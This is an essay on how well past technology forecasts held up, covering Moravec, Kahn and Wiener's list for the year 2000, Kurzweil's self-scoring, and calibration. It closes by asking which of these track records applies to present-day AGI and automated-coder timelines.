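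Moravec explained his final estimate of the brain's computing power in *Rise of the Robots*. The retina detects edges and movement in about a million small regions of an image, roughly ten times a second. A computer needs at least 100 instructions to do this once for one region, which makes a billion instructions per second for the whole retina. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing tissue, so he multiplied by 75,000 and rounded up to 100 trillion. This assumes that a gram of brain does as much computing as a gram of retina.

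A typical personal computer of 1999 fell short by a factor of at least a million, or 20 doublings. Moravec thought that closing the gap would take 30 or 40 years "at the present pace", and gave a date of 2040. His estimate fits the rates he gave for earlier decades, when computing power for a given price doubled every 18 months to two years. But he had just written that it doubled every year in the 1990s, and at that rate the gap would have closed by about 2020. Even a forecaster with a good trend has to choose which period's rate to extend.

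The hardware forecast in Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) came true early. In 2004, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, and together they performed more than 10 trillion operations per second. That met the book's hardware requirement several years before the predicted date of 2010 and for less than the predicted price, but it didn't produce anything like a human mind. Moravec's adviser John McCarthy had long argued that computers were already fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. He joked that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

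Moravec was right about hardware 16 years ahead, but his 11-year forecast about household robots was wrong. In 1999 he expected robots as big as people, with minds like a lizard's, to be vacuuming, dusting and taking out the garbage by 2010. The small robot vacuum cleaners he expected to come first did go on sale, but the larger machine didn't arrive on time.

In July 2026, Infobae reported that Moravec had told a journalist from *New York* magazine that his 1988 prediction was more or less on track. If human-level AI arrives in 2028, people will probably remember him as right all along, even though he was wrong about when household robots would arrive and made two early plans that nobody funded.

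The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. When this didn't happen, he changed the text to "the 1970s and 1980s". When a forecaster moves a date but keeps the same argument, readers can't tell what the forecaster has learned.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. The list is a good test because it is long, its deadline was 33 years away, and other people scored it. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked a panel to rate the innovations and found that fewer than half had arrived in time.

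Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that about 45% of the forecasts were judged accurate. Eight experts independently rated each forecast on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a remarkable prediction that came true, 2 a good prediction that came true, 3 "not yet", and 5 "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

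This rule can give odd results. If four experts rate a forecast 1 and the other four rate it 3, the average is 2 and the forecast passes, even though half the panel thinks it hasn't happened. If seven experts rate another forecast 2 and one rates it 3, the average is 2.125 and it fails. Muehlhauser thought combining the ratings differently probably wouldn't change the overall picture much, but he didn't have the individual ratings to check.

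The forecasts the panel rated best included cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts straight to people's homes. Those it rated worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Kahn's Hudson Institute had also forecast undersea colonies and artificial moons to light cities.

Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. He thought this was because people could already see in 1967 that computing and communication equipment was getting steadily better and cheaper. Better equipment made new uses possible, and lower costs let more people experiment with it, which kept the trend going.

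This is plausible, but Albright found the explanation after seeing which of the nine fields had done best, and one of them was bound to rank first. Moravec's hardware forecasts provide some independent support, because he extended the same kind of price trend and it held. They also suggest a limit to using such trends, since he could predict when computers would be powerful and cheap but not when anybody would know how to make them think.

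### Strict and generous scoring

Hines, who runs a graduate programme in forecasting at the University of Houston, was surprised by how badly Kahn and Wiener had done. He had earlier put his own team's accuracy at about 67%. So he went through the same hundred innovations himself, trying to be strict, and decided that 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% had come close. His strict score is within a few points of the panel's, and counting the near misses as successes would raise it to 74%.

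The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has given his own predictions much higher scores. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he assessed the 147 predictions for 2009 that he had made about a decade earlier in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He rated 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and three as wrong.

| Scorer | What counts as correct | Share correct |
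|---|---|---|
| Albright's panel, on Kahn and Wiener | Average rating of 2 or lower | About 45% |
| Hines, on Kahn and Wiener | Clearly happened by 2000 | 49% |
| Hines, on Kahn and Wiener | Happened or came close | 74% |
| Kurzweil, on himself | Entirely correct | 78% |
| Kurzweil, on himself | Entirely or essentially correct | 86% |
| Kurzweil, on himself | At least partly correct | 98% |

Kurzweil and a critic disagreed about whether his prediction that "three-dimensional chips are commonly used" had come true. These chips have layers of circuits stacked on top of one another. Kurzweil counted the prediction as true because manufacturers were stacking circuits in most image sensors and in chips with tiny moving parts, though he conceded that the technique wasn't yet common in all chips. He also cited a forecast that chips using one newer stacking method would make up only 6% of the market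 by 2015. He was right if "commonly used" means that ordinary products contain three-dimensional chips, but wrong if it means that most chips are three-dimensional. He never said how many chips would be enough, so he and the critic could agree on every fact about the chip industry and still score the prediction differently.

Timing also makes predictions hard to score. Kurzweil predicted telephones that translate speech. None were on sale in June 2009, so anyone scoring the prediction that summer would have marked it wrong. By December, he says, translation apps were among the most popular on several kinds of phone. He also rated predictions "essentially correct" if he thought they would come true within a few years, arguing that the book made predictions for decades rather than exact years. A delay of a few years would still matter to someone planning a product for 2009.

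Kurzweil had some reason to complain about his critics. One of them listed three correct predictions and five false ones, which makes Kurzweil's accuracy look like 38%, and ignored the other 139. But Kurzweil's own list is also selective, since it comes from one book. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year annually. It wasn't, and including such predictions would lower his score.

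Forecasters can also get a high score by choosing easy questions. The economist Bryan Caplan once reported that he had won all 23 of his settled bets. He had mostly waited for people to make extreme claims and then bet against them. This shows good judgement, and his willingness to take a bet is informative. But somebody who only bets against dramatic changes will rarely warn us of one early, so Caplan's score can't be compared with Kurzweil's.

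### Forecasts that were too cautious

A list like Kahn and Wiener's is better at revealing overestimates than underestimates, because scorers check whether each item happened but don't penalize the list for omitting an important technology. LEAP's open forecasts have the opposite problem, since only underestimates can be detected before the deadline. Forecasts of a quantity are more informative because the result can be higher or lower than predicted.

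In 1972 John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, said it was reasonable to assume that computers would be ten times as fast by 1990. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine called this a miss, because computers were 2,250 times as fast 25 years after he spoke. That is one doubling every 2.2 years, while Kemeny's forecast implied one every 5.4 years. At a steady pace, computers would have been about 260 times as fast by 1990, or 26 times his forecast. He may have meant "at least ten times", which would make him right, but a planner who relied on his number would have been badly unprepared.

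He was much too cautious about speed but mostly right about what people would do with computers. The magazine gave him credit for predicting personalised newspapers. It gave him only partial credit for predicting that customers would search shops' stock by computer, because he hadn't foreseen companies like Amazon.

Experts were also too cautious in the very early days of computing. In *Predicting the market evolution of computers*, Schnaars and Carvalho (2004) read what people had published about computers' prospects between the mid-1940s and 1964. They concluded that experts failed to foresee how computers would change people's lives only before 1950, so the popular story that nobody saw the computer revolution coming applies to a few years at most.

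Forecasts for robotics, by contrast, were too early. Moravec recalls that experts in the 1950s were so impressed by computers' ability to calculate that they expected robots to clean floors and mow lawns within a decade or two. They could have made this mistake even if they underestimated how fast computers would become, because they also badly underestimated how much computing a robot needs. These two errors would partly cancel, so comparing the predicted date with the outcome would reveal only their net effect.

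### Why a hit rate is not calibration

Kahn and Wiener's 45% would be a good result if they had given each innovation a 45% chance, but a terrible one if they had been sure of them all. To measure calibration, we need to know how confident forecasters were, and most technology forecasters never said. Even a percentage in a prediction may not be a probability. In 1950, Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000 machines would pass his test 30% of the time, but the 30% was the machines' success rate, not his confidence in the prediction.

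Kahn and Wiener came closer than most. They wrote that a responsible expert could be found to argue for the "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. Muehlhauser considers two possible readings, that they expected 90–95% of the innovations to happen, or that they thought 90–95% of them had a good chance, perhaps 65–90% each.

He favours the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one in favour mean a probability of 83%, so each of the hundred innovations on the main list should have been more likely than that. He concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. For comparison, he cites a review of experiments in which untrained people answered general knowledge questions. When they said they were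 90% sure, they were typically right 70–80% of the time.

If Kahn and Wiener had given every innovation a 90% chance, their Brier score would be 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Even on the more generous reading, a 75% chance for each, they would have scored 0.34.

The hundred forecasts weren't independent, since a slowdown in the economy or in government research would have delayed many of them together. This makes a large shortfall from bad luck more likely, but probably not likely enough to explain the actual result. If every pair of outcomes had a correlation of 0.1, the share that came true would have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points around the expected 90%. The actual share was 45 points below the expected one.

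Muehlhauser is cautious about this result, partly because Kahn and Wiener wrote that they weren't trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, although their book contains hundreds of statements that read like predictions. Nobody asked other experts for their probabilities in 1967, so we can't tell whether 45% was better or worse than an informed reader would have managed.

Long-range forecasts are also bad training for forecasters. Armstrong and Sotala point to psychological research showing that experts perform best on repetitive tasks with quick feedback. A person who forecasts 30 years ahead will see the result once or twice in a career, if at all. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied experts' forecasts, mostly about politics and economics, and found that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years out.

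Tetlock's result and Albright's 80% for computing after 33 years don't necessarily conflict. A revolution can depend on a chain of accidents, whereas computers kept getting cheaper because thousands of engineers in many companies were working on it, so one failed project made little difference. How far ahead a forecast looks matters less when it extends such a trend. Moravec's household robots needed several new abilities to work reliably in the same machine, and his forecast failed after only 11 years.

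### Which record applies to AI

How reliable today's AI forecasts look depends on which of these records we compare them with. Suppose someone says that AGI is very likely by 2035. This has about a 45% chance of coming true if we treat it like a typical entry on Kahn and Wiener's list, and about an 80% chance if we treat it like one of their forecasts about computers and communication. Past predictions of human-level AI have a success rate of zero, but that would be true of any list of them until human-level AI exists.

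Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that comes from "grind", meaning a lot of money and hard work, from progress that needs a new insight. People can forecast grind fairly well. Even for video games, which take plenty of creative work, predicted release dates are usually too optimistic but not wildly so. New insights are harder to predict, and mathematicians rarely try to say when someone will prove a famous conjecture. Moravec treated AI as grind, but Armstrong and Sotala object that people who argue from computing power seldom show that no new insight is needed.

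They also suggest testing a trend by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, seems to have needed little more than a market economy and no great catastrophe, so it would probably have survived many such changes. The recent growth in training runs looks more fragile because it depends on a few companies' willingness to keep spending more. Patel expects further increases in spending to become much harder after 2030.

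Most modern timeline forecasts combine the two kinds of prediction, a trend and an estimate of the level it must reach. In the AI Futures Project's models, the trend in time horizons resembles Moravec's price chart, and the horizon required for AC resembles his estimate of the brain, which rose a hundredfold in about 25 years. Cotra's biological anchors have the same structure. The record of computing forecasts is a reason to trust the trends, but it provides little support for any estimate of the required level.

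Forecasters still have reason to use trends rather than defer to experts. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) concluded from several case studies that models were better than expert judgement and that experts were generally overconfident. A model at least separates the trend from the requirement, so a critic can accept one and reject the other.

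The best comparison also depends on the milestone. An AI company can use an automated coder (AC) in its own data centre as soon as it has one, so AC forecasts most resemble the computing forecasts that did well. A household robot has to deal with stairs, pets and broken equipment, and other companies have to build it and persuade people to buy it. Forecasts about such products have a much worse record. Someone could reasonably accept a forecaster's AC date if it rests on a well-measured trend, yet add many years to the same forecaster's date for automating all physical work.
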